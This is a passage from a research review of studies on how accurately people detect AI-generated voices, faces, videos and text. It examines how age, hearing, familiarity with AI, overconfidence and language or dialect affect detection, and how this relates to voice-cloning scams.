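I would also be careful about ruling out hearing loss, though the paper's title might suggest it. With both groups combined, people who struggled to hear digits in noise were slightly worse at spotting synthetic speech. This result applies to people who hear fairly well, because the researchers excluded anyone with a hearing aid and the older participants' estimated hearing was close to normal on average. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) notes that research on deepfake detection has largely overlooked hearing ability, although more than 430 million people worldwide have disabling hearing loss.

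Other studies disagree about whether the ability to detect synthetic voices declines with age. The review of earlier work in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* found that demographics made little difference except for a decline with age. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites a study of people aged 18 to 64 in which older German speakers were less likely to detect AI-generated audio. But Müller and Choong saw no meaningful trend with age in 2026, although older players had done worse in the 2021 game. Their age chart stops at 49, so it doesn't cover the people Herrmann and Cui tested.

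The result from Barrington and colleagues is harder to dismiss. Among their listeners, who were aged 18 to 77, age had no significant effect on telling cloned voices from real ones. Taken at face value, their estimate rules out a difference of more than about four percentage points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. But that calculation assumes a steady trend across all ages, and the sample can't have included many people over 65, since the mean age was 35 with a standard deviation of 12.

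The kind of voice probably also matters. WaveNet voices are generic, come from an older system, and have cues that a good listener can notice. The best clones have almost none, so younger listeners lose their advantage. If so, the age gap for voices will shrink as cloning improves, because younger listeners will become worse at detecting fakes.

### Faces

In *When fakes feel real*, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 61 adults aged 18 to 37 and 86 aged 60 to 89 each judge 80 faces, half of them photographs and half deepfakes. Participants lay in a brain scanner, saw each face for three seconds and then rated how likely it was to be real. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −5 (certainly fake) to 5 (certainly real).

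| Average rating | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Deepfakes | 0.43 | 1.28 |

Both groups rated the deepfakes as more real than the photographs, an effect psychologists call hyperrealism. The difference was 0.25 points for younger adults and 1.11 for older ones. As with the WaveNet voices, the groups agreed about the genuine items and differed only on the fakes, which is again evidence against a general tendency to trust as the explanation for the age difference.

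But this failure differs from the one in the voice experiments. Herrmann and Cui's older listeners could tell the voices apart, but less well than younger listeners. Washburn's older viewers responded more strongly than younger viewers to whatever distinguished real and synthetic faces, but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so their accuracy was well below chance.

Washburn and colleagues suggest this is because image generators tend to produce average-looking faces, which feel familiar, and older people rely more on familiarity when making judgements. The experiment didn't measure familiarity, so this remains a guess. The brain scans don't confirm it either. The anterior insula, a region that responds to untrustworthy faces, was less active when people looked at deepfakes, but the researchers found no significant difference there between the age groups.

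Slow reactions are unlikely to explain the gap between the age groups. Participants had three seconds to respond, and the computer recorded a missed response as zero, the midpoint of the scale. Missed responses would have pulled the older group's ratings towards zero and made the gap smaller.

The images are a bigger problem. Washburn and colleagues made them with StyleGAN2, a face generator Nvidia researchers described in 2020, and kept only those without obvious flaws. With newer images, hyperrealism can disappear. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) used faces from Adobe Firefly, which uses a different method, diffusion. Participants, all aged 18 to 30, called about 74% of real faces real and only 43% of the synthetic ones.

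The age gap seems more durable than hyperrealism. Kim and Kim (2026) had already studied age differences with still deepfakes, which Washburn and colleagues believed nobody had done. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* tested 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Average accuracy was 85%, far above the figure in the meta-analyses. It fell by 0.6 percentage points per year of age among people using phones and by 0.2 among people using computers, or about 24 and 9 points respectively over 40 years.

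A small screen may hide the details that show a portrait is synthetic, especially from someone whose eyesight has worsened. But participants chose their own devices, few older people used computers, and those who did may differ in other ways from older people who used phones. On phones, women in their sixties scored 16 points lower than men of the same age. No such difference appeared among younger adults or on computers. Confidence in spotting AI and exposure to it accounted for part of the decline with age, but most of the decline remained unexplained.

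The 85% also warrants some caution because two-thirds of the pictures were synthetic, so a person who answered "AI" every time might score about 67%. Response bias could explain part of the age gap, if older people answered "real" more often. Still, accuracy fell faster with age on ChatGPT-4o's portraits, which fooled more people than Imagen's. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, and better ones might widen the gap or, as may be happening with voices, fool young people as well.

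### Video

For video, the evidence is older and less consistent. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies, mostly of video, that appeared by the end of 2023. In studies that asked people directly whether a clip was fake, average accuracy ranged from about 58% to 75%. One of these studies, by Doss and colleagues, found that older people did worse. It also found educators more vulnerable than students, perhaps partly because educators tend to be older. Three other studies found no relationship with age.

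The three studies that found no age effect are weak tests and could easily have missed a real difference between old and young viewers. Washburn and colleagues point out that the studies' designers weren't studying age and that some included few older adults. Two of the studies also didn't measure detection in the usual way. In one, participants rated how accurate it was that Kim Kardashian had said she manipulated people online for money. In another, they rated how fake some videos of Donald Trump and Barack Obama seemed. Such ratings depend on what people already think of the celebrity or politician as well as on what they see.

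Older people may also misjudge their own ability. In *AI virtual digital human influencers vs. human influencers*, older viewers of short health videos were confident they could recognise AI presenters, but they used no consistent method to judge. One said that a single look was usually enough.

### Whether skill with faces carries over to voices

People who are good at spotting fake faces do not seem to be much better than others at spotting fake voices, so a bank or a family probably could not identify vulnerable people with a single test. Ivory and colleagues asked 172 young adults to judge 40 faces and 40 voices, with the voices taken from Lavan and colleagues' set of clones and genuine recordings. Participants classified 65% of the faces correctly but only 54% of the voices, with average d′ values of 0.85 and 0.20. Performance on one task explained about 2% of the variation in the other,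 and the relationship narrowly missed statistical significance.

Ivory and colleagues conclude that detection may be a separate skill for each medium, but the voice task was probably too hard to show this. With 20 cloned and 20 genuine voices per person, chance alone would give d′ scores a standard deviation of about 0.40 even if everybody had the same ability, and the actual figure was 0.45. Most of the differences between listeners were therefore probably due to chance, and such differences would not be expected to correlate with skill at detecting fake faces. The two skills could still be moderately related.

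People who were confident in judging faces were generally confident in judging voices too. Their confidence weakly predicted accuracy for faces but not for voices, where the correlation was very slightly negative. On this evidence, a young adult who is certain that a caller is genuine is no more likely to be right than one who has doubts. The study included nobody over 30, so it can't show whether older people who struggle with synthetic voices also tend to struggle with synthetic faces.

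### Children and teenagers

There is much less research on young people. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, children judged whether texts and images came from people or AI, and they generally couldn't tell. They did slightly better with objects and artwork than with faces and texts, and they tended to call faces human whether they were or not. Children who used technology more often at home were less accurate, so frequent use doesn't seem to teach the skill.

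Adults also struggle with faces and text, so this doesn't prove that children are worse than their parents. Detection shows some sign of improving with age among teenagers. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites a study of people aged 13 to 23 who couldn't distinguish AI-written from human-written text overall, though the older participants and those at college were more accurate. Neither study used voices. Together with the decline in later life, these results are weak evidence that detection peaks in early adulthood, but no study has given children, young adults and old people the same test.

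### From the laboratory to a real call

The older volunteers in these experiments were unusually capable. Washburn's older volunteers had to be in generally good health and pass a cognitive screening test, and they averaged 17 years of education, two more than the younger group. Herrmann and Cui recruited through an online platform for paid tasks, which selects for people at ease with computers. Neither sample represents older people with failing memory, and the earlier evidence on phishing and judgement suggests that they are at greater risk. The gap between young people and the older population as a whole may therefore be larger than these studies found.

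The studies nearly always used strangers' voices. A mother who has heard her daughter speak for decades might notice a wrong rhythm or an odd choice of word, and two studies in Somoray and colleagues' review did find that familiarity with the person in a deepfake helped people detect it. But in a fake kidnapping call, the mother is frightened and hears crying and a few words over a phone line. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) notes that most listening tests use short, neutral sentences and leave out the urgency, claims of authority and emotional appeals that scammers rely on. It is hard to guess whether familiarity would outweigh these conditions, and harder still to guess whether that depends on age.

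Participants in most of these experiments also knew that some items were fake, which a person answering the phone usually doesn't. Somoray and colleagues describe studies in which people watched manipulated videos without being told, to see whether they would notice. In one, participants had to guess the purpose of the study, and none of them mentioned manipulation. Being told to look for fakes may help older people most, because many wouldn't otherwise have been suspicious. Washburn and colleagues cite a survey by iProov, a company that sells identity checks, in which 39% of people aged 65 and over had never heard of deepfakes.

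Barrington and colleagues' experiment with pairs of voices, in which nobody mentioned AI, comes closest to testing unsuspecting listeners of different ages. Older listeners were no more likely than younger ones to judge that a voice and its clone belonged to the same person, though few of them can have been over 65.

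## Digital literacy and familiarity with AI

Older people may be worse at spotting some fakes because they know less about computers and AI, rather than because of ageing itself. If so, teaching people about the technology could protect them at any age. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers use "literacy" to mean several different things.

### What researchers measure

Self-rated internet skill is what people believe they can do with devices and websites, while tested knowledge is what they can demonstrate. Frequency of AI use is how often they use tools such as ChatGPT. Knowledge of what AI can fake includes knowing that a stranger can clone a relative's voice.

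The sample items below come from three studies. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, tested American students on faces and videos. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 US adults short, silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them AI-generated. The third is the study of news texts by Loth and colleagues, described earlier.

| Name of the measure | Sample item | What it captures |
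|---|---|---|
| Power use (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | "I think most technological gadgets are complicated to use" (agreement lowers the score) | Self-rated skill |
| Digital skill (Xue and colleagues) | "I can learn new technologies easily" | Self-rated skill |
| Digital literacy (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | Understanding of the word "phishing", from none to full | Self-rated knowledge |
| AI use (Xue and colleagues) | How often the person uses ChatGPT, from "never" to "always" | Frequency of AI use |
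| AI literacy (Xue and colleagues) | "I can distinguish if I interact with an AI or a 'real human'" | Self-rated ability to spot AI |
| Fake-news familiarity (Loth and colleagues) | "Completely unfamiliar" to "completely familiar" | Self-rated awareness of fakes |

None of these measures is a test. The digital literacy scale comes closest, since it covers 21 computer and internet terms, but participants only rate how well they understand each one. In a test, they might have to pick the correct definition of "phishing" from a list.

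The AI measures also have problems. Xue and colleagues averaged people's use of ten tools, so someone who "always" used ChatGPT but never used the other nine would score 1.4 out of 5, about the average for the whole sample. On their AI literacy scale, people rate themselves on almost the same ability that the experiment then measures. None of these studies tested whether participants knew what AI can now fake.

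### What predicted detection among students

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 2,203 undergraduates with an average age just under 20 rated 200 faces from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). Half of the faces were photographs and half came from StyleGAN2, the generator that Washburn and colleagues used. In the second, 1,901 undergraduates rated 70 ten-second videos of people talking, half of them face-swapped deepfakes. About half of the students saw the videos without sound.

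The students also filled in the scales for power use and digital literacy and solved seven puzzles that measure analytical thinking, here the habit of checking the first answer that comes to mind. In one puzzle, Mark and Adam's ages add up to 28, Mark is 20 years older, and the student must work out Adam's age. Many people think of 8, but the answer is 4. Other questionnaires covered mood, awareness of bodily sensations and how much students enjoy hard thinking.

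The researchers measured detection with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a student gives a randomly chosen genuine item a higher "real" rating than a randomly chosen fake. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. As with d′, a general leaning towards "fake" or "real" doesn't raise the score.

| | Faces | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.53 | 0.67 |
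| Variation explained by all predictors together | 1% (not significant) | 10% |
| Analytical thinking | No effect found | Better detection, f² = 0.01 |
| Power use | No effect found | Better detection, f² = 0.003 |
| Digital literacy | No effect found | No effect found |
| Positive mood | No effect found | Worse detection, f² = 0.005 |

The statistic f² compares the variation that one predictor explains with the variation that the whole model leaves unexplained. By convention, 0.02 counts as a small effect, and all three effects on video were below that. A student who solved all seven puzzles would be expected to have an AUC only about 0.04 higher than one who solved none. The three scales account for less than 2 of the 10 percentage points of variation explained. The rest must come from overlap between predictors or from the model's other variables, which were age, sex and whether the video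 had sound.

I put little weight on the result for power use. The paper reports F = 2.43 and p = 0.032, but for a single predictor that F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.12. The researchers may have used a more complicated test than they describe.

None of the scales predicted students' AUC scores for faces. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.08, whereas chance would have produced about 0.04 if every student had been guessing, so some students did respond to the faces differently from others.

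The participants were nearly all young adults at one university, and they probably differed little in how well they understood words like "phishing". The study therefore doesn't rule out that gaining basic digital literacy helps people who have very little of it.

Studies of more varied groups of adults don't show much benefit from formal education either. Somoray and colleagues found in their review that education, income and profession made no difference to how well people detected deepfakes, while analytical thinking and cognitive ability helped. Analytical thinkers may do better partly because they take more time. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) found that people were more accurate the longer they looked at a portrait, and that those who judged quickly did little better than guessing.

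### Practice with AI's output

Familiarity with AI has a much larger effect in one study of text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine native English speakers to read 60 articles, half from American publications and half by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The five readers who often used chatbots for writing or editing caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. The other four, who used chatbots only for other purposes or not at all, caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged about 52%.

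Those rates give a d′ of about 3.3 for the regular users and 0.1 for the other readers. A greater tendency to suspect AI can't explain the gap, because the regular users mistook far fewer human-written texts for AI. The other readers were still nearly as confident, at 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4 for the regular users.

The comparison involves only nine people, and the regular users, who did work such as editing and copywriting, may already have been good readers. But the researchers recruited four of these five users before knowing how well they would score. They had noticed that one person who edited AI text daily was almost perfect, so they looked for others with similar backgrounds, and all four did well. Over five rounds and 300 articles, a majority vote of the five was wrong only once.

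Some of this skill was specific to certain models. The readers looked for words that chatbots overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". One reader had never used Anthropic's Claude and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the round that included it. Another caught only 17% of articles by o1-pro, then a new OpenAI model, and none after the researchers instructed the model to write more like a human. These models all date from 2024, and people who learned to spot their writing may not recognise text from today's models.

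Two other studies found no benefit from everyday use of technology. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who often used language models were no better at recognising AI text than people who rarely did, and age, gender and education made no significant difference. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) describes a study by Chein and colleagues in which the ability to solve unfamiliar problems predicted how well people recognised AI text, but smartphone and social media use did not.

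These results are compatible if detection depends on the kind of practice people have had. Russell's weaker group included people who used chatbots, but not for writing. People who edit AI prose every day see its patterns, which people who ask a chatbot for recipes have little reason to notice. Neither activity gives people practice with synthetic speech, which may be why frequent AI users were no better at spotting the AI callers in Heiding and colleagues' phone experiment.

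Practice may also help less when the fakes contain few clues. Pavão recruited 165 participants, mainly through personal, professional and social media networks, and suspects that they knew more about AI than most people. They correctly classified only 54% of the portraits they saw, half of which were real and half the most convincing results from the image generator Midjourney. If so, their familiarity with AI wasn't enough to make them reliable at this task, but the study didn't include a less experienced group to show whether it helped at all.

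### Better judgement or more suspicion

The study of news texts by Loth and colleagues appears to support the idea that literacy helps people detect deception. Among its 154 participants, self-rated familiarity with fake news correlated at 0.35 with accuracy at telling human from machine writing, and at 0.29 with accuracy at telling legitimate news from fake. Political extremity was barely correlated with either (−0.10 and −0.05). The researchers conclude that prebunking should focus on how people judge where a text came from rather than on demographic groups. But they report no results for age or education, though they collected data on both, so they haven't shown that familiarity matters more than age.

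The correlation may also arise because people who know a lot about fake news are simply quicker to suspect a machine. That would make them look more accurate in a test like the follow-up, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), where about 98% of the texts were machine-written. The follow-up also divided participants into "Skeptics", who gave low ratings to everything, and "Believers", who trusted most of what they read, a difference in response bias rather than in the ability to tell texts apart.

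The follow-up adds little support for the original correlations. It reports that 1,054 participants each judged at least five texts, which would make at least 5,270 judgements, but it gives a total of 2,318. Its main correlations also match those from the smaller study to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely in a sample almost seven times as large.

Xue and colleagues offer a better test, because half of their videos were genuine. Participants who rated their AI literacy higher, or who used more AI tools, were more accurate. Neither measure was significantly linked to response bias, so these participants don't seem to have simply called more videos fake. This is modest evidence that familiarity with AI helps people tell genuine videos from fake ones. But the researchers didn't adjust the accuracy comparison for age, and younger people may have been both more familiar with AI and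 better at the task for other reasons.

Training can also help people tell AI-generated content from real content. Kamali and colleagues found that their half-hour course helped intelligence analysts do this, but the course taught them to look for specific flaws, which is different from general experience online.

### Overconfidence

Knowing more may also make people overconfident. Xue and colleagues measured overconfidence as overestimation (expecting to get more answers right than one does), overplacement (ranking oneself too high against others), and overprecision (being too certain of individual answers).

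On average, participants expected to classify 61.9% of the videos correctly and classified 62.5% correctly, so they didn't overestimate their accuracy. Their average confidence in individual answers, 63.7%, was also close to their accuracy. But on average they placed themselves at the 63rd percentile of Americans, when the true average in the sample was by definition the 50th.

Roughly the lowest-scoring quarter of participants got 45% right after expecting 59%, while the top group got 82% right after expecting 64%. Xue and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the idea that incompetent people don't realise they are incompetent. Much of the pattern is probably due to luck. Each person judged only 18 videos, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points in the scores, and the actual figure was 14. People can't predict their luck, so they will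 tend to look overconfident if bad luck lowers their score and underconfident if good luck raises it.

Overconfidence rose with AI literacy, and luck can't explain that rise. For each extra point on the seven-point literacy scale, people overestimated their accuracy by about 11 percentage points more. Some of this is circular, because people who say they can spot AI will naturally predict a high score, but their predictions still exceeded their actual scores. Using more AI tools was also associated with all three forms of overconfidence, though more weakly. Self-rated digital skill wasn't associated with any of them.

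*What you see is not what you get anymore* reports a similar result for pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors. In the study, 104 German-speaking adults classified 50 images and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers then calculated Brier scores, which measure the gap between confidence and correctness. Lower scores are better, and someone who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25. People who regularly used AI tools scored 0.272, compared with 0.207 for people who had never used them, although the regular users got slightly more answers right. The size of the difference is uncertain because only 14 people had never used AI tools and participants may have used the confidence scale in different ways.

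The same study shows that people can stay confident when a better generator fools them. Participants recognised 87% of the images from a model called Kolors as AI-generated, but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. Their average confidence fell only from 71 to 65 out of 100, and their most confident answers about FLUX.1-dev images were the least accurate. People who have learned to look for impossible shadows and bent lines may take their absence as proof that a picture is real.

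Overconfidence also appears with voices and with videos that have sound. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, 22 listeners heard the openings of scam calls and correctly classified only 37.5% of them as human or AI. When they were wrong, they were often moderately to highly confident. The clips used only two human speakers and two AI voices, so the below-chance score may reflect those four voices more than the listeners' ability. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), participants' confidence exceeded their accuracy on two sets of deepfakes, and more confident participants were more accurate on only one set.

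This could matter for real scams because a confident person has less reason to check. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) cites research in which overconfident people were less likely to verify information with outside sources. A parent who is sure they would recognise a cloned voice may not hang up and ring their child. But none of these experiments let participants check, so they don't show how often overconfidence leads to a loss.

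### Whether literacy explains the effect of age

Unfamiliarity with technology does not seem to fully explain why older people do worse. *What you see is not what you get anymore* found that each step up in age band, roughly ten years, lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 12%, even after accounting for education, use of AI tools and work with images. None of those characteristics had a clear effect. In Kim and Kim's study of AI portraits, exposure to AI and confidence in spotting it explained only part of the decline with age.

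In the German study, people aged 18 to 24 averaged 65% correct and those aged 55 to 64 averaged 59%, a small gap. The older group had only ten people, and the study included nobody over 64. The study also measured AI use more carefully than knowledge of what AI can fake, so a better measure of literacy might explain more of the gap.

In that study, differences of any kind between people accounted for less than 1% of the variation in whether an answer was right, while differences between images accounted for 24%. On that evidence, the picture someone saw predicts a mistake far better than their age, education or experience with AI.

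Age also predicted overconfidence in Xue and colleagues' study, even when the analysis accounted for AI literacy, AI use and digital skill. With each additional 15 years of age, participants overestimated their percentile rank by about 9 more points. Older participants were less accurate than younger ones but didn't rate themselves correspondingly lower. Less familiarity with AI can't explain this, because participants who were less familiar with AI were less overconfident.

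### More time online, more fakes

Skilled users may also encounter more deceptive content because they spend more time where it appears, which could cancel out any advantage they have in spotting it. Someone who encounters 50% more fakes must fall for them at a rate one-third lower to make the same number of mistakes. The regular chatbot users in Russell and colleagues' study missed 7% of AI-written articles, while the others missed 43%, a difference that would easily offset that much extra exposure. The advantage linked to power use among Pehlivanoglu's students was tiny and would be far too small to offset it.

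None of these studies measured how many scams or fakes people encountered in daily life, so it is unknown which effect is larger. The heavy losses among young adults in the Taiwanese fraud survey may be partly due to how much time they spend online.

Frequent AI users may also share more of what they see. Among Xue and colleagues' participants, AI use was more strongly linked to willingness to share the videos than any other characteristic, including age and education. People one standard deviation above average in AI use rated their willingness about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale, where the average rating was 2.4. The ratings covered genuine videos as well as fakes, and some people might share a fake as a joke and say so. If they don't say it's fake, their friends and relatives may see more fakes too, however good they are at spotting them.

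## Language, dialect and accent

San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, note that most research on people's ability to spot synthetic voices uses English. This leaves several questions open. People may find fakes harder to spot in a language they speak poorly. They may also be more likely to assume that a voice is human when they hear it in a familiar dialect. AI may let criminals contact people whose language the criminals don't speak, which would expose those people to more attempts at deception, however good they are at spotting fakes.

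### Fakes in a foreign language

Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good As A Coin Toss*, asked 1,276 people to classify images, silent videos, audio clips and videos with sound as authentic or synthetic. The online surveys imitated a social media feed, and participants reported which languages they spoke fluently. They were right 51.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. They correctly classified 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of those that contained anything synthetic. Those rates imply very low sensitivity (a d′ of about 0.09) and a bias towards answering "real" (a criterion of about 0.33).

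They did slightly better on clips in a language they spoke.

| Type of clip | Correct, fluent language | Correct, foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 55.3% | 52.3% |
| Silent video | 52.0% | 49.5% |
| Video with sound | 56.5% | 52.0% |

Three more correct answers in a hundred is a small advantage, and some of it may have nothing to do with understanding the words, because the gap was almost as large for silent videos as for audio. Cooke and colleagues suggest that people are more sensitive to both visual and audible flaws when they know the language. The foreign-language clips may instead have happened to be harder. If most participants spoke the same language, the clips in languages they knew and the clips in languages they didn't would mostly have had different speakers. The researchers also analysed tens of thousands of answers as if each came from a different person, which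 makes small differences look more certain than they are.

Sound helped even when participants didn't know the language. Thirty of the videos were shown with sound in one survey and without it in another, and accuracy was 55.9% with sound and 50.7% without. The improvement was only slightly larger for languages participants knew than for foreign ones. Some of the useful clues are therefore probably features such as breathing, rhythm and sound quality, which listeners can notice without understanding the words.

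Cooke and colleagues conclude that people who speak only one language may be easier to deceive than multilingual people. They didn't test this directly, because they compared known languages with foreign ones rather than monolingual participants with multilingual ones. Few people would obey a caller they couldn't understand at all. The people most at risk are probably those who know enough English to follow a caller's instructions but not enough to notice odd phrasing. Classifying people only by whether a language is fluent or foreign to them can't identify this group.

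In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, older people were also less accurate with every type of media, and age explained about 4% of the variation between participants. The decline was steepest for audio and for videos with sound, which younger people classified best and older people worst. Cooke and colleagues suspect that hearing loss is partly responsible. They also suggest that older people depend more on combining what they see with what they hear, and so may miss flaws in either. Both ideas are speculative, and Herrmann and Cui's test with filtered speech gives some reason to doubt the first. Self-rated knowledge of synthetic media made no significant difference. People who called themselves highly familiar with it scored 51.9%, and those who called themselves unfamiliar scored 51.1%.

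*Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) tested whether fake speech is more convincing in some languages than in others. Its participants, 281 tested in English and 248 in Mandarin, were all fluent in the language they heard. When they judged one clip at a time, they caught 73% of the fakes and accepted 68% of the genuine recordings, and detection was no easier in one language than in the other. According to Nautilus' *Is That Really Your Boss on the Phone?* (2023), both groups listened for naturalness, but English speakers also paid attention to breathing, and Mandarin speakers to cadence and pacing.

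Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023), in *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China in 2022. Each person judged images, speech or news text, with the speech and text in the main language of their country. Most people were guessing, and in all three countries they judged most of the items to be human-made. The text came from GPT-3 and the speech from Tacotron 2, both long out of date, so convincing fakes in German and Mandarin are not new. But neither study tested people in a second language.

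Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021), in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, came closer to doing so. In their online game, 105 native English speakers did slightly better than 367 other players at recognising fake English speech. When Müller and Choong repeated the game with newer voices, native speakers had no significant advantage. The newer voices may contain too few flaws to give native speakers an advantage, or the non-native players in the second game may have spoken better English. Players in both games had chosen to play in English, so probably few of them struggled with the language.

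Other recent experiments also had conflicting results. San Segundo and colleagues tested 54 native speakers of Spanish or Japanese, who were right 59% of the time overall and did better in their own language. By contrast, *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) describes two forensic voice examiners who work on cases in Czech and did no worse in English. They caught 94% of fully synthetic English sentences from an older system, YourTTS, but only 65% of those from ElevenLabs. In Czech, the figures were 84% and 63%. The comparison between languages is rough because the speakers differed, but the voice system clearly mattered more than the language.

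In Czech, one examiner accepted every genuine sentence but missed most of the fully synthetic ones from ElevenLabs, while the other flagged genuine speech as synthetic. An average of only two people gives little indication of how well an expert would do in either language.

These studies suggest that people who are comfortable in a second language are at most slightly worse at detecting fakes in it. They provide much less evidence about people with limited English, who may also need different training. In *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features* (2024), training changed how unsure undergraduates were about audio deepfakes, and the change differed between native and non-native English speakers.

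### Accents that sound local

Neil Kirk, a psychologist at Abertay University in Dundee, studied whether a local dialect makes an AI voice seem more human. For *Eh?* (2025), he used recordings of six everyday phrases in Scottish Standard English and in Dundonian, the dialect of Dundee. For example, "The dog had five puppies" is "The doag had fev puppies" in Dundonian. AI software turned the recordings into new voices. A hundred people, most of them Scottish, and another hundred from southern and eastern England judged whether each voice was human or AI.

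The Scottish group did better than chance at telling human and AI voices apart, and dialect had no significant effect on how well they did so. But they leaned towards answering "human", mostly when the voice spoke Dundonian. The English group was worse at telling the voices apart and leaned towards "human" more evenly across the two dialects. Abertay University's *Study shows that AI can convincingly mimic regional dialects* reports that Scottish participants correctly identified genuine voices 57% of the time, compared with 52% for English participants.

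Kirk's explanation is that Scottish people are used to technology that neither understands their speech nor sounds like them, so they assume that a voice speaking their dialect must be human. Another is that people have more trust in someone who sounds like a neighbour. The first experiments can't distinguish between the two, but a later one, reported in *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'* (2026), favours Kirk's, because telling listeners that AI could produce Scottish dialects made them answer "human" less often. The more even pattern among English listeners also fits his explanation, since they may not expect a machine to speak with any kind of Scottish accent.

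Kirk's participants judged whether voices were human from short phrases about things like puppies. Nobody asked them for money, so the experiments don't show whether people would trust a voice they thought was human with a bank password. In an interview with Quinn in *Too Authentic to be Synthetic*, Kirk suggested that a Scottish listener might suspect a caller with a southern English accent but assume that one with a local accent worked at the nearby branch of their bank. This is plausible, but his experiments didn't test it. He also said that criminals may not have used local accents this way yet.

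If using a local accent does work, it could take less work than cloning a relative's voice, because a caller with a generic Dundee accent could ring anyone in the city without first finding a recording of a relative. But the pronunciation in Kirk's AI voices came from human recordings, so his experiments don't show that software could produce convincing Dundonian by itself, as a gang with no Dundonian speaker would need it to do.

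An accent can also help convince someone that a caller is a particular person, and voice-cloning software can copy it. In 2019 the head of a British energy company sent almost a quarter of a million dollars to a scammer who used a deepfake of his boss's voice. The executive recognised his boss's "slight German accent" and the melody of his speech, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Nautilus.

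Relatives sometimes catch a fake caller because the language is wrong. For *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, Lam, Lau and colleagues (2026) held 23 focus groups in Hong Kong in 2023 with 142 people aged 55 or over. One participant wasn't fooled by a caller posing as their son, and explained, "He speaks in Shanghainese with me." Nothing in the account suggests that the caller used AI, and a human impostor who didn't know the family could easily have used the wrong language too.

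Such a cue works only as long as criminals don't know which language a family speaks or can't produce it. One voice message from the son could reveal the language and give them the sample they need to clone his voice. Mai told Nautilus in 2023 that only a lack of training data would make someone harder to imitate in a particular language or dialect. The protection will therefore probably last longest in languages with few recordings, and it will weaken as developers collect more. If a caller claiming to be their son speaks Cantonese instead of the Shanghainese he always speaks with them, parents have a reason to hang up, but fluent Shanghainese doesn't prove that the caller is their son.

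The voice gave less protection to another participant in Hong Kong, who received a call from someone who pretended to be his son and sounded very like him. He passed the phone to his wife, who also thought the voices were very similar. He doesn't seem to have known whether he was hearing a clone or a human impersonator. ADM+S Centre's *Whose voice is it anyway?* (2026) recommends a family safe word for urgent requests. A safe word would work against both, in any language, provided the caller hasn't learned it.

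### Reaching people in their own language

Phone scams used to require a criminal who spoke the victim's language. Language models and synthetic voices remove that requirement for widely spoken languages, so a gang could call immigrants in their first language or start targeting another country without hiring new staff. Immigrants who were safe because few criminals spoke their language might start getting regular calls.

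Scammers could already reach many large language communities, including Cantonese speakers, without AI. Lam and colleagues cite a survey of 1,061 older adults in Hong Kong in which 56.1% had encountered fraud at some time in their lives and 27.6% had encountered phone scams. A rise in scam calls in Mandarin or Spanish would not by itself show that AI was responsible, because many criminals who speak those languages could make the calls themselves.

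AI should help scammers most in smaller languages, which few of them speak. But developers have the least training data for those languages, so the software may also work worst in them. Speakers of a language with a few million speakers might be the most exposed, if there are enough recordings to train a good synthetic voice but few scammers who speak it. This is a guess based on how the technology works, and only data on scam calls by language could test it.

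The complaint figures discussed earlier are sorted by age and type of fraud, not by language, so they can't show whether immigrants and people with limited English lose more money than others, or how often AI is involved in their losses. Even figures sorted by language might undercount these groups. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, says people who face language barriers may have fewer chances to learn about AI scams and how to report them. It developed and tested educational materials with community organisations, but its account includes no victim numbers. Shame and fear of losing face can also prevent reporting, even without a language barrier, as they did for many older people in the Hong Kong survey.

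Some of these disadvantages affect what people can do after the call more than whether they can spot a fake. A recent immigrant may not know which number to ring to check that a message came from the tax office, or may have no relatives nearby to ask. The laboratory tests don't measure this, so the extra risk to people with limited English may be larger than a small gap in detection suggests.

### Fakes and false alarms in Sudan

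Research outside rich countries and East Asia is much rarer. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied reactions in Sudan, where the army has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023. When Mohamed wrote, AI-made material was still a small part of the false content in circulation, most of which was false text or genuine pictures with misleading descriptions.

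In March 2024 a news presenter posted a recording on X in which the head of Sudan's army, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, found that the recording was AI-generated. Mohamed collected 106 of the most-liked comments on the post and judged that 82% expressed distrust of it and 9% expressed trust.

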